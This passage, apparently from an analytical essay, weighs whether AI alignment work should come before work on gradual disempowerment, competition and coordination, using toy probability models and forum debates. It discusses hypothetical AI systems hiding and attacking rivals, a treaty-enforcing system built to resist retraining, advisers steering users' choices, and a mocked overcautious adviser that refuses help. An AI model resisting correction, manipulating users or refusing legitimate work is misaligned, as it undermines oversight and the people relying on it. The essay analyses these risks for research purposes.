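A year's work also won't necessarily raise *a* and *s* by the same amount. With *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.3, alignment is the better choice only if a year's work would raise *a* by more than about 2.7 times as much as it would raise *s* (0.8 divided by 0.3). With the values swapped, it only has to raise *a* by more than three-eighths as much. So besides showing that alignment is necessary, a defender has to show that it is the weaker factor, that effort improves it more easily, or some combination of the two. The claim that aligned systems would by themselves make *s* high needs its own argument, and Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, doubts that decision-makers would see some of the problems.

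The model also overstates the value of work on *s*, because *s* combines many problems and nobody works on all of them at once. They include avoiding war between aligned systems, preventing coups and keeping human influence over the economy. If an *s* of 0.3 is the product of five separate parts, each with a chance of about 0.79, raising one part by a percentage point adds about 0.003 to the total. Raising *a* from 0.8 by a point adds about the same, because the gain is proportional to the total divided by the factor being raised. Once *s* is divided this way, working on one part of it has almost no advantage over working on *a*.

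A critic could also divide *a*, for instance into finding alignment methods and getting everyone to use them. Writers disagree about how many separate problems there are. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson treats gradual disempowerment as a useful lens on other risks, such as power concentration, rather than as an important risk of its own kind. He would presumably not give it its own factor, while Kulveit would.

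Adding more factors doesn't help either. Commenting on an analysis of how fragile the value of the future is, Shulman pointed out that when an outcome is the product of many factors that are mostly wrong, there seems to be a lot to gain, but after any one intervention most of the other factors will still be wrong and the result will still be an extreme failure. With ten factors at 0.5 each, the product is about 0.001, and perfecting one of them only raises it to about 0.002. The more independent things have to go right, the less any single line of work, including alignment, can achieve.

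### Remedies that do not run through AI

Some remedies rely on people rather than AI. Governments could agree to slow AI development while human officials still govern. Courts can hold a company liable for the harm its systems cause, which gives the company a reason to be careful. A constitution can reserve the offices of judge, minister and general for humans. Shulman, one of the main defenders of the focus on alignment, wrote that the more important coordination problems seem to come earlier, between humans in the development phase. He meant this as a reason to doubt the value of technical research on how AI agents interact, but it also counts against the claim that every remedy has to wait for aligned systems.

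Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of this type. They include a progressive tax on revenue generated by AI, mandatory human oversight of key decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and cultural norms in favour of human influence. Mowshowitz goes through the list and doubts that much of it would hold:

- On the tax, he thinks nearly all income may come from AI in one way or another, and firms could disguise it as the income of people who work under an AI's direction.
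- On oversight, he asks what good it does if the overseers know that they can't follow the decisions and will probably lose their jobs if they slow things down.
- On ownership, he expects many people to agree to act as a front for an AI system.

He also argues that anyone who thinks the world can't agree to pause AI development should not expect it to agree to restrain how AI is used, because restraining use would take far more coordination.

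These doubts support the defenders only in part. They suggest that remedies that rely on people weaken as AI improves, and that AI systems would then have to do the enforcing. They do not show that alignment would make the remedies work. A front man who works for an aligned AI can evade the ownership rules just as well, and a country with lax rules still attracts business when everyone's systems are obedient. The defenders are left with the narrower claim that once AI does most of the governing, no remedy will last unless those systems are aligned. A treaty or liability law that takes effect earlier does not need aligned AI, and it could even raise *a* by giving researchers more time and companies a stronger reason to use what the researchers find.

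The claim that alignment comes "first" is also ambiguous, because a remedy may need aligned systems before it can operate and still need preparation long before then. Mowshowitz considers the plan of solving alignment and then asking the aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment. He prefers this to asking AI to solve alignment itself, because the hardest questions would go to a system that people already had reason to trust. He would not make it the main plan, because some steps are irreversible. For example, if companies have already made very powerful systems generally available, many of the options the AI might have recommended are gone. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* discusses delegation to future AI among the typical responses to his argument. Forethought recommends starting early on the design of institutions for new areas of governance, such as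 the rights of digital beings and claims to property in space.

### Competition decides whether alignment methods get used

The necessity argument holds that competition can't be controlled without alignment, but alignment also depends on controlling competition. Commenting on Mowshowitz's two phases, Kulveit granted that they help to explain the problem but worried that people would take them to mean that Phase 2 starts only after alignment is solved. He thinks Phase 2 is already complicating Phase 1. His example is the call to rouse American patriotism for a life-or-death contest with China over AI, and he warned that such collective forces are much easier to summon than to control. Some developers already feel they have to move fast so that their nation wins. Kulveit thinks people close to the work partly deceive themselves about how much individual control they have, and even about who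 the "we" is that AI is supposed to be aligned with.

Shulman, one of the defenders, called competition the main reason why anybody would give inadequately aligned systems "long enough leashes to bring catastrophe". In one route he described, a party introduces rogue AI systems, which then outcompete the others because they avoid the alignment tax. He argued that competition does its damage through misalignment, so better alignment would prevent that damage. The same reasoning can also support reducing competition, since there would then be less pressure to give inadequately aligned systems so much freedom.

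Suppose a company finds a way to make its models reliably honest, but the method makes them 15 per cent slower. A rival without the method wins customers, so the company stops using it. Researchers could fix this by reducing the slowdown to 2 per cent, or regulators could require both companies to use the method. In the model, *a* becomes the chance that good methods exist multiplied by the chance that companies use them. If those chances are 0.9 and 0.5, *a* is 0.45, and raising the chance of use by one percentage point adds almost twice as much to *a* as raising the chance that good methods exist by the same amount. The claim that alignment has priority is then compatible with sending the next person to work on regulation.

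The companies' incentives reduce this worry but don't remove it. A system that ignores its customers will not sell, and Critch accepted that developers hold systems back until they are reliable enough. But he thought they would set the threshold at what benefits each system's owners and keeps them competitive, and that a system could meet it and still be far from reliable enough for a world economy that preserves human life.

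Critch and Christiano ended up close to agreement on this point. Critch wrote that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they seemed to broadly agree, and that alignment is more likely to succeed if people understand the technical problem better, coordinate better to favour aligned systems, or become wiser. A co-author of Kulveit et al. similarly wrote that a good part of the reason to study gradual disempowerment is that it probably increases the risk of takeover, although the paper does little to explain this. If that is right, someone concerned only about takeover still has a reason to support some work on structural risk.

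### Whether solving intent alignment first could raise the risk

In the cases so far, progress on alignment always helped, though sometimes less than other work would have. But it can do harm if it makes the rest go worse. If progress on alignment raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 but spreads dangerous power so widely that *s* falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the chance of a good outcome drops from 0.20 to 0.18.

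John Nay, who works on AI and law, has argued that something like this would happen. He thinks the danger would be much greater with intent-aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) than with AGI aligned to society's values. The owners of intent-aligned systems would suddenly have much more power than everyone else, and their advantages would probably compound. They would then have a reason to obstruct any later attempt to align AI with society, because they would lose that power. Solving intent alignment would help align AI with society only if everyone who had such a system wanted the same things. Nay therefore wants technical work on systems that absorb a regularly updated set of shared values. Those values would come from democratic deliberation and authoritative ways of settling conflicts, both run by humans. He thinks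 the United States already has well-developed institutions of this type.

One reader answered that every intention includes an unspoken condition not to disrupt society, so strong enough intent alignment would also produce alignment with society. Nay replied that many people intend such disruption. He is plainly right, since anyone planning a coup intends to disrupt society.

Another reader explained why so many researchers work on intent alignment. They doubt that a very powerful system trained with current methods could faithfully pursue any goal without sliding into power-seeking. Nay said that this applies at least as much to intent alignment, because an individual's instructions are less complete and less careful than society's values. But if both face this difficulty, nobody can install society's values until somebody overcomes it. The order that Nay wants also seems hard to keep, because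 a developer who can make a system follow values that a legislature has settled could presumably make it follow the chief executive's. His argument is stronger as a claim about which goals developers should choose, and who should be allowed to choose them, than as a reason to stop research on getting systems to adopt a goal.

Of the readers who were more hopeful about intent alignment, some wanted AI spread so widely that no group could dominate, and others wanted a thoughtful, altruistic team to have it and use it to work through moral questions faster. Nay guessed that the world would end up somewhere in between. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd describes such a future. He knows of good arguments that it is not inevitable but finds it "frighteningly likely" even if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment.

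Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people in charge like power and because aligning a system with instructions seems easier than aligning it with values. Whoever has the first one could try a "pivotal act", a step that stops anyone else from building another. If AI improves only gradually, this would mean hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the world for new ones. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare. If no one stops new projects, more and more owners will have AGIs that can improve themselves. One owner eventually orders their AGI to hide, build up automated factories, develop new weapons and attack.

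Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation. In Herd's version the first to attack probably wins, so there is no later round in which to punish anyone. The risk of an attack also grows with the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. With nine owners, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about 41 per cent. With a hundred, it is less than 1 in 20,000. Herd notes that the nuclear standoff, which people have survived so far, has only nine participants.

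Most of this depends on a first attack succeeding. Herd cites an analysis in which Eli Tyre concludes that a pivotal act is necessary if the weapons can be developed cheaply or quietly and either attack beats defence or a lead in intelligence decides the outcome. Tyre finds these assumptions reasonable because an attacker can search for whichever kind of weapon satisfies them. But the other owners' AGIs would be looking for the attacker's factories and the power they use, and if enough of a victim's forces survive to strike back, deterrence can work as it has between nuclear states. Herd doesn't estimate how likely the attacker is to stay hidden long enough, and the scenario is much less frightening if that is unlikely.

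Even if Herd is right about all of it, he has shown only that *s* may be very low, not that alignment lowers it. If AGIs spread in the same way without alignment, the world would have many systems that nobody controls. Alignment makes things worse only if it speeds the spread, for example because owners deploy systems they would otherwise have been afraid to use. Herd concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, and he hoped for a peaceful one. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI, enforce it with as little force as possible, share the benefits broadly, and use their systems to work out how to align AI with human values in general. He wrote that he was not sure he wanted to keep helping with alignment until he understood the consequences better, but every step of this plan requires an AI that does what its owners ask.

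## The argument that aligned systems would help solve the other risks

Even if every remedy for the other dangers needs aligned AI, the remedies could still fail once people have it. Many defenders therefore go beyond the necessity argument and claim that trustworthy AI systems would make the remaining problems manageable by helping people foresee dangers, negotiate and design better institutions. In the model *a* × *s*, progress on *a* would then raise *s* as well. If it raised *s* enough, the next researcher could do more good working on alignment even where *s* is the smaller factor.

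Defenders disagree about how aligned systems would help. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, thinks aligned systems can design systems that cooperate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks people will ask AI advisers which arrangements end in disempowerment and will avoid those. Shulman thinks a few powerful governments will strike a bargain once their own AI systems truthfully warn them that they face destruction.

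### Systems that design cooperative systems

In the comments under Critch's 2021 post, Kosoy agreed that AI systems that faithfully serve different users might interact in a way that leaves everyone worse off, and that designing the systems differently might prevent this. But she thought people could hand that design work to the first aligned systems, even if those systems were not good at cooperating themselves. She added that an uncooperative system has an incentive to make itself cooperative if it sees even a small chance that its peers will do the same. She found it plausible that the problem of cooperation reduces to aligning single systems, but she wanted more research on the question.

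An example shows why a small chance could be enough. Suppose two systems each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A system that adopts the rule "cooperate with anyone who follows this rule, and with nobody else" still gets 1 with an uncooperative peer, and gets 3 with a peer that has the same rule. If the chance of meeting a peer with the same rule is *p*, adopting the rule gains 2*p* on average, which is positive however small *p* is.

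The rule works only if a system can tell who else follows it. A cheat that passes for a follower gets 5, so cheats have an incentive to pose as followers. If a share *f* of all peers are convincing fakes, the honest system loses 1 to each, and its average gain falls to 2*p* − *f*. With 5 per cent genuine followers and 20 per cent fakes, a system that adopts the rule loses an average of 0.1 per encounter. Kosoy's argument is therefore strong only if AI systems can reliably inspect one another. Critch counted transparency among the bargaining problems he wanted people to study. Shulman sided with Kosoy because he thought aligned systems, once smart enough, could do the research on how AI agents interact.

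A commenter in another forum thread gave a reason to doubt that aligned systems would be good at bargaining. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, and most people are naive about subtle bargaining problems, so a system could learn their mistakes even if its developers had solved the harder parts of alignment. The commenter also did not expect commercial pressure to produce this skill. The objection is about competence, so it applies even to a system that wants to do right by its owner.

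### AI diplomats in an arms race

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic. He proposed a test case in which several small states are in a literal arms race and each has its own AGI diplomat. He asked whether the diplomats would stop the race. They might instead compete to be the first to make a binding threat, because if one state has credibly committed to attack unless its neighbour disarms, the neighbour can only give in or fight. States with less sophisticated diplomats might also refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that they would eventually lose their power under it.

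The standard model of bargaining over war makes both worries more precise. War destroys resources, so there is usually some peaceful split that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 0.6 probability of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state would expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the weaker 40 − 10 = 30. Any agreement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

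The talks can still fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. A state that seems stronger than it is gets a better split, so a diplomat perfectly aligned with its state will bluff whenever that helps the state. The other side has no more reason to believe this diplomat than to believe a treaty inspector that works for its rival.

The odds of winning can also change. Suppose the weaker state expects its rival's chance of winning to rise to 0.9 next year. A war would then be worth 0 to the weaker state (10 − 10) and 80 to the rival, so a new agreement would leave the weaker state with 20 at most. It can get 30 by fighting now. The rival may promise never to reopen the agreement, but nobody can enforce that promise. A smarter adviser makes matters worse if all it does is predict the shift more accurately.

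AI might also supply the missing enforcement. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese superintelligences design a joint system, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to enforce the treaty between them, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. A commenter cited this as a sign that coordination would be at least as easy as the alternatives, and noted that the two sides reach their treaty even though one of the superintelligences is misaligned. The scenario is fictional, however, and like the joint treaty inspector, such a system would help only if both governments agreed on its goals and could check that it had them. The weaker state in the example could then rely on the promise it was given.

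### Advisers who warn of disempowerment

Greenblatt's version requires less of AI systems, since they do not have to reach agreements with each other. In the debate over *Gradual Disempowerment*, he wrote that developers will train AI systems to give advice, and that people will ask them what would happen under various ways of governing companies, states and AI. If the systems predict that an arrangement would end with people losing all their power, he argued, people will choose a different one. He found it hard to believe that alignment would be solved but nobody would ask, or nobody would take the answer seriously.

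Greenblatt expects the people who run organisations to be too savvy to hand them to an AI that serves a mission instead of its controllers. He relies on their self-interest. If a board were about to let an AI run the company according to its written mission, with no right to recall it, an honest adviser would tell the directors that within five years they would have no say. Even directors who didn't care about humanity would then have reason to keep the right of recall, to protect their own jobs and influence. If some organisations go astray anyway, Greenblatt expects the rest of the world, with advisers of its own, to use the courts or other means against them.

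He accepted that advice might not solve problems that need coordination. He also accepted that some people would probably use AI to seize power, and that they could deceive everyone else by blocking or manipulating access to good advisers. He granted that in principle everybody could seek power and end up with almost nothing because of the damage they did to each other, but he had not seen a plausible case of this and thought *Gradual Disempowerment* did not provide one.

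Kulveit asked who "we" are in the claim that we will ask aligned systems for help. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers mostly serve the logic of the institutions they nominally lead, largely without noticing, and get a share of the power, money and status in return. He also imagined someone asking an AI adviser for help. It politely answers that the country is on the way to disempowerment and needs massive reform, but that it can't help destabilise the government because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching it. It then offers the user mental health advice instead.

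The joke's serious point is that most people will get their advisers from companies and governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit writes that on the current path a superhuman AI will not be somebody's faithful personal representative, running in their garage. The smarter a system is, the more likely a powerful company or government made it. By the time a superhuman AI exists, weaker AI will already have spread through those institutions and reduced their need for people. Assuming that the system serves an ordinary person means assuming that individuals have somehow gained much of the power that states and corporations hold today.

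This argument is convincing about ordinary citizens, but less so about directors, large shareholders and ministers, who have a lot to lose and can pay for their own advisers. If Greenblatt is right, some humans will keep power, though perhaps only a few. Kulveit would still call that outcome disempowerment for nearly everyone. Greenblatt, like Davidson, treats it as a separate danger, a human power grab, which has different remedies.

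### The shell game

Kulveit's title refers to the shell game, in which a swindler moves a pea from one shell to another. He took the name from an earlier post about alignment plans in which the hard part always happens in a component nobody is examining. He sees the same pattern in replies to gradual disempowerment. People who worry about lost income hear that the state will redistribute, and people who worry about the state hear that democratic culture will hold it to account. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but it relies on another institution that is weakening for the same reason.

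Relying on AI advisers could be another shell game, because the word "adviser" hides the hard part of the plan, which is getting powerful people to ask the right questions, believe unwelcome answers and act on them together. Still, this objection does not refute the plan. People lose the influence they get from wages and taxes when nobody needs their labour, but an adviser aligned with a person gives the same advice whether or not that person can do useful work. Other people do still decide who gets access to such an adviser and what it is allowed to say. Kulveit, who warned of such shell games, granted that gradual disempowerment may be just another problem that better thinking can solve.

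Duvenaud expects people to hear about AI's biases, and sometimes notice them, but still find AI the most trustworthy source they have, as many people do with Wikipedia on contested political topics. This supports Greenblatt's argument, because people would listen to AI advice. It also means a slant in a few widely used AI advisers would affect decisions everywhere at once.

### Monkeys with human representatives

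Duvenaud also offered an analogy for people whose AI representatives serve them perfectly. A population of monkeys lives in a large, valuable forest next to a city, where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. Other people, companies and government bodies in the city care about their own growth and security. The representatives see what is happening, but because they also have to look after the monkeys, they can't always earn as much as people who don't. Over time they become a small, weak constituency. The government taxes the forest and companies bid for it, and even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

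The story's representatives are fully aligned, so the analogy does test the defenders' claim. It shows that honest, clever help may not be enough if the clients contribute nothing to the economy. But the analogy also assumes something the defenders deny, because its city is full of independent humans who serve no monkey. Their counterparts would be AI systems that serve no person, and if such systems are common, alignment has failed for a large part of the AI population. Kulveit would answer that these systems serve institutions, which brings back the dispute about whether directors and ministers would give up control.

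The analogy also assumes that the monkeys must lose their land once they earn less. Their representatives could have warned them much earlier, when the monkeys still owned the forest and the city had to deal with them. The representatives could also have asked for a law against taxing or buying the forest. Whether the monkeys would go broke without such a law depends on how much it costs to keep them and how fast the city grows. Duvenaud described the analogy as the closest simple one he had found and invited people to point out where it fails.

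### Governments that learn of their own destruction

Shulman's version concerns the most powerful actors. He pointed out in 2021 that the United States had a GDP of over $20 trillion, or over $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and that China had over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. The US-allied group and China made up about two-fifths of the total, and he thought the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. Such governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

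Shulman's argument required only modest alignment. If a government's AI does not blatantly lie about humanity's coming extermination, it will tell the leaders that war or unregulated havens for AI would kill them along with everybody else. At home, aligned advisers would notice if an AI company or its products tried to overthrow the government, and would help to stop it. Abroad, a handful of states could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain and rich enough to accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman concluded that good one-to-one alignment basically blocks the production web. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it.

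A commenter answered with a story about a war in which nobody lies, adapted from the Flash War story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's original, two countries each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other and its allies if it detects an attack. In one variant, the system retaliates automatically. In another, human officers have public instructions to retaliate when it reports an attack. In both, one country's system malfunctions and everyone dies. Critch accepted that more accurate detection would lower the risk, but he also blamed the practice of deterring threats with threats.

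In the commenter's version, nothing malfunctions. Leaders delegate most military decisions to AI systems that are mostly intent aligned, mistakenly believing that the systems are extremely competent at this. The systems recommend to their leaders commitments to retaliate on a hair trigger, and persuade them in good faith that the strategy is sound and will not end in catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they think their best chance is to keep delegating. Each system remains unsure how determined the other side is, and they fight until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed for good. Throughout, both the people and the systems believe they are doing what is best for their own side.

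Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, or would choose to. He expected that an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction would not be awful at forecasting that risk. He granted that failed bargaining could end in mutual destruction, but thought this outcome should not be very surprising on average, because the AI would give calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates as 5 per cent likely happen about one time in twenty.

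With calibrated forecasts, leaders would not all be confident and wrong, as they are in the commenter's story, but they could still go to war. Suppose their advisers report a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe in every major crisis, and leaders accept it each time because backing down looks worse. After fourteen such crises, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 per cent. Shulman allowed for something like this when he wrote that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks even if both had aligned advisers, although he thought they probably would not.

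The commenter was less sure that leaders would recognise incompetence. They might see a system outperform people in many fields and wrongly infer that it would do so in war, and competition might make them eager to deploy it before checking. Armed forces have relied on overconfident bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge correctly, it might be because research on cooperation between AI systems had supplied realistic test environments and tools for seeing how the systems reason about each other. In that case, alignment alone would not have prevented the war.

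Research on military AI partly supports both men. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because of the institutions around it, and that war may not offer the same conditions. A system that detects card fraud, for instance, learns from millions of transactions under stable rules, but there has been no war between two AI commands for a system to learn from. This supports the commenter, because good results in business are weak evidence of good judgement in war. But the article also predicts that armed forces will use AI mostly in more orderly settings, which makes the complete delegation in the story less likely.

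Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, is more worried about delegation. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that armed forces do not necessarily want to take humans out of the loop, but competition may push them to. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, once asked how his country should respond to rivals whose machines made worse but faster decisions. A 2026 article in War Room, a US Army War College publication, argues that the American military's plans for human decision-makers rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people will think and work alongside AI. It warns that when people's actions stop matching their beliefs, they may cope honestly at first and then dishonestly. An officer who believes she is checking a system's recommendations, but can no longer keep up, could end up approving them unchecked.

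The Flash War story may be hardest to apply to nuclear weapons, because intercontinental missiles take time to arrive. A participant in a forum discussion of flash wars argued that a government that receives an alert can wait while satellites and other sensors refute it. He thought fully automating nuclear command was basically a decision to attack, which would make sense only at the end of the decision window, when leaders were confident that an attack was under way. The writer he was answering accepted these limits but still worried that a very fast cyber conflict could accidentally spill into nuclear command systems and cause an ordinary nuclear war.

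### Whether leaders would act on a warning

Critch, who did not share Shulman's confidence, put at least a 10 per cent chance on a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures gradually loosen control over their technology until people die out. Shulman thought leaders would respond to imminent annihilation as they have responded to the danger of nuclear war, rather than as they have responded to climate change. A government that prevents its own extinction gets the benefit itself, whereas one that cuts emissions pays the costs now for a benefit that goes mostly to other countries and later generations.

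Another participant, who had studied AI takeover scenarios, made the same comparison and drew on the history of nuclear near misses. If ten near misses each had an even chance of escalating, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 1 in 1,024. The many near misses that did not lead to war are therefore evidence that something reliably pulls leaders back, though this evidence is weaker than it looks because, if one had escalated, there might be nobody left to record them.

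The comparison with nuclear war fits a danger that is sudden, visible and easy to blame on someone, such as the end of the production web, when the oxygen is running out. The slow loss of influence looks more like climate change, since each step brings profits now and most of the harm falls later and on other people. An adviser could accurately warn the president that the current policy will leave citizens powerless in forty years, and the president could still keep the policy because the election is next year.

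One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues for AI gods. Nothing would stop this as long as voters can see the connection and the vote still decides who governs. But by the time people are starving, it may be years too late for the most useful measures.

Shulman also pictures a government that knows what it wants its adviser to do. Duvenaud described a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AGI internally while officials disagree about its constitution, the document that sets its goals. Some want it to care about world peace and others want it to put domestic interests first, so the AGI ends up with a muddle of directives, as language models have today. It never achieves global cooperation. Factions keep competing to edit the constitution until the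 system settles on the growth of one particular power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalized. This can happen without anyone ignoring a warning, because the AI's instructions never make global survival its first concern.

### Whether coordination gets easier as everyone gets smarter

Duvenaud traced much of the disagreement to one empirical question: whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In these problems, each party does better by acting in a way that harms everyone if they all do it. He said he was not certain of the answer. He granted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, because an AI that truly served someone might find a way to keep them out of such problems. But he expected races to the bottom to stay hard to avoid, since competition works on so many levels at once. For him, the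 main question was how difficult it would be to coordinate. He thought people might be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is difficult they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

Another participant compared very good alignment to people becoming smarter and thinking faster. Each person would get better at finding and setting up ways to coordinate, but also at subverting them for selfish ends. He thought the first ability would more likely than not outpace the second, though he wasn't sure.

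Both abilities appear in a simple test of whether an agreement holds. Suppose several companies have promised not to run a dangerous type of training. A company keeps its promise if the gain from cheating is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. (The numbers here are invented.)

| | Before advanced AI | After advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | 10 | 30 |
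| Penalty | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of detection needed | more than 25% | more than 75% |
| Actual chance of detection | 30% | 60% |
| Does the agreement hold? | Yes | No |

AI doubles the chance of catching a cheat to 60 per cent, but the agreement still collapses because a secret lead has become three times as valuable. If the parties also doubled the penalty, they would need only a 37.5 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating. Smarter advisers could suggest the larger penalty, but the parties would still have to agree to it and carry it out.

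History does not settle which effect is stronger. Greenblatt's critics point to existing corruption, arms races and coordination failures, and expect AI to make them worse. One cited the AI race itself, in which companies and nations put being first ahead of being careful. A sceptic of this view asked why there is so much prosperity if coordination is so hard. Greenblatt argued more narrowly that today's failures waste resources and shift power between humans, but he saw no reason why they would shift it from humans to something else. *Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this inference because institutions have so far always needed people to run them. Past coordination failures may therefore be weak evidence for either position.

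The word "together" also matters. In the arms-race example, the states with weaker diplomats have the most reason to refuse an agreement they can't fully understand. If AI makes a few parties much smarter than the rest, coordination can become harder even if each party has an aligned adviser.

### Advice for people with unwise preferences

The argument so far assumes that people want the help their advisers could give. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is torn about this. In his optimistic moods he agrees with Greenblatt and Christiano that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask what is coming and what they can do about it, and the answer can include new ways to coordinate. But he also has a pessimistic, half-serious "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that is supposed to satisfy people's preferences will not create wisdom they lack.

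Suppose a minister's flagship programme is slowly handing control of the state to AI systems. She wants the country to flourish, but she also wants to keep her party united, keep her beliefs and avoid hearing that the programme is a mistake. An AI would go against some of these wishes whether it raised the subject every morning or respected her mood. Byrnes notes that when a choice has one good and one bad consequence, the AI can push a person either way by making one of them more vivid. In such cases, the person may have no fixed preference for the AI to follow.

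This weakens Christiano's main argument against the production web, that an outcome as terrible for the owners as death shows their AI systems did not serve them. Byrnes thinks this inference is invalid when preferences conflict. If people prefer not to rock the boat, or not to think too hard about some question, an AI can follow those preferences about as well as possible and the people can still end up miserable or dead. But the objection seems too strong for Christiano's most extreme cases. Almost everyone cares more about staying alive than about not rocking the boat, and an AI that ranked these the other way round would have badly misunderstood its owner.

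Developers could train the AI to give more weight to what people would want on reflection. Byrnes agrees that this might work, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, and he sees problems with relying on that:

- People who are not yet wise decide how to train AI and whether to use it, and some of them will not want such a system.
- Working out what someone would want on reflection is philosophically difficult.
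- An AI that is meant to make people wiser influences them by design. Much of the appeal of an obedient AI was that humans could correct its mistakes, and if the system is shaping their judgement, its developers may have to get it right the first time.

He also gave his optimistic side some replies, though he was not sure he believed any of them. For example, methods such as debate between AI systems might deal with the philosophical difficulty, and the people who build the most powerful AI might be unusually wise.

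Duvenaud found a related difficulty in testing whether a model can mislead the people who rely on it. He thinks decision-makers will usually misunderstand something important about their situation, even after consulting a language model at length. Testers could count only the misunderstandings that lead to a wrong decision, but then they would effectively be asking the model to talk people into the decision it considers right. Its explanations would lose much of their value, which is that people can use them to correct the model.

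Kulveit worries about what happens when a powerful AI works out the implications of contradictory values. Christiano has proposed training an AI to imitate a person who has help from many copies of the current AI, then repeating the process with the improved version. Kulveit thinks that if such a process starts from an incoherent bundle of values, it could end up almost anywhere, including very bad places. He recalled a book reviewer who was unwilling to play along with philosophical arguments because a clever enough philosopher might lead him, step by step, to the conclusion that angry seagulls should peck out his eyes. An AI would be much better than any philosopher at making such arguments.

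Another participant agreed that the extrapolation could end anywhere but denied that this was an existential danger, because people can tell an AI that follows instructions not to extrapolate their values to conclusions that involve their own torture or death. That seems right for conclusions anyone would recognise as horrible. Such instructions help less when every step looks like a modest improvement and people discover only at the end that they have given up something they cared about. Kulveit does not think researchers can assume the problem away or simply leave it to future systems. But he also reported that existing AI models already do a lot of this extrapolation, with results that sometimes seem "surprisingly sane".

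If some people use good advice and others refuse it, the losses may be limited. One commenter borrowed Christiano's argument about people who care little about the long-term future. Such people lose some influence to those who care more, but only once, and the rest of humanity keeps its share. Similarly, if only 1 per cent of people listened to their advisers, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold without vanishing. The listeners could then help others to listen. This is somewhat reassuring about extinction, but an outcome in which 99 per cent of people have no influence is close to what the critics fear.

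### Which problems can wait for better AI

A blunt form of the defenders' argument is that if an aligned AGI can't solve gradual disempowerment, or at least notice it and tell people to stop, then humans can't either, so there is no point in humans working on it now. One reader, trying to reconstruct Kulveit's position, replied that real systems will have uneven abilities. Commercial demand may produce AI that is superhuman at coding and sales but weak at messy social problems, which are hard to learn from existing data and may be hard to train for.

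Help from aligned systems may also come too late. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems to aligned superintelligence, and they look for the exceptions. Some problems arise before superintelligence exists. A hair-trigger military system could be one, since armed forces may adopt it while AI's judgments about war are still poor.

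The other problems come later, but they have to be dealt with early, partly because early decisions set precedents. If the first courts to rule on AI systems treat them as mere property, or let them own companies, later courts will start from that ruling. Some measures also take a long time to work. A treaty, for example, can take years to negotiate.

A third reason is that people can agree on fair terms more easily before they know who will come out ahead. In the bargaining example, the two states might both have accepted a binding agreement to share the territory evenly before either knew whose weapons would improve faster. Once both know the odds are shifting towards one of them, an aligned adviser can explain to the weaker state how good that agreement would have been, but it can't restore the uncertainty that would have made the stronger state sign it.

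MacAskill and Moorhouse also count work that changes how people will use superintelligent help. Such work can make the help arrive sooner, make it better or change who has access to it. The last two closely match the weak points in the defenders' argument, that advisers may serve only the people who already hold power and may strengthen whatever preferences those people have. Some of this work is alignment research, such as making systems that give honest advice when the user would prefer flattery. Some of it is political, such as deciding that a country's citizens should have advisers as good as their government's and finding a way to pay for them. Someone has to start that political work before the government has a strong reason to refuse.

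## Whether competition would wear down human control anyway

Firms and states that look after human interests could end up owning very little if they grow more slowly than those that don't, even if their AI systems serve them faithfully. Critch fears an outcome of this kind. Defenders reply that once AI systems are aligned, looking after people takes so few resources that it would barely put firms and states at a competitive disadvantage.

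### Copying the rival's strategy

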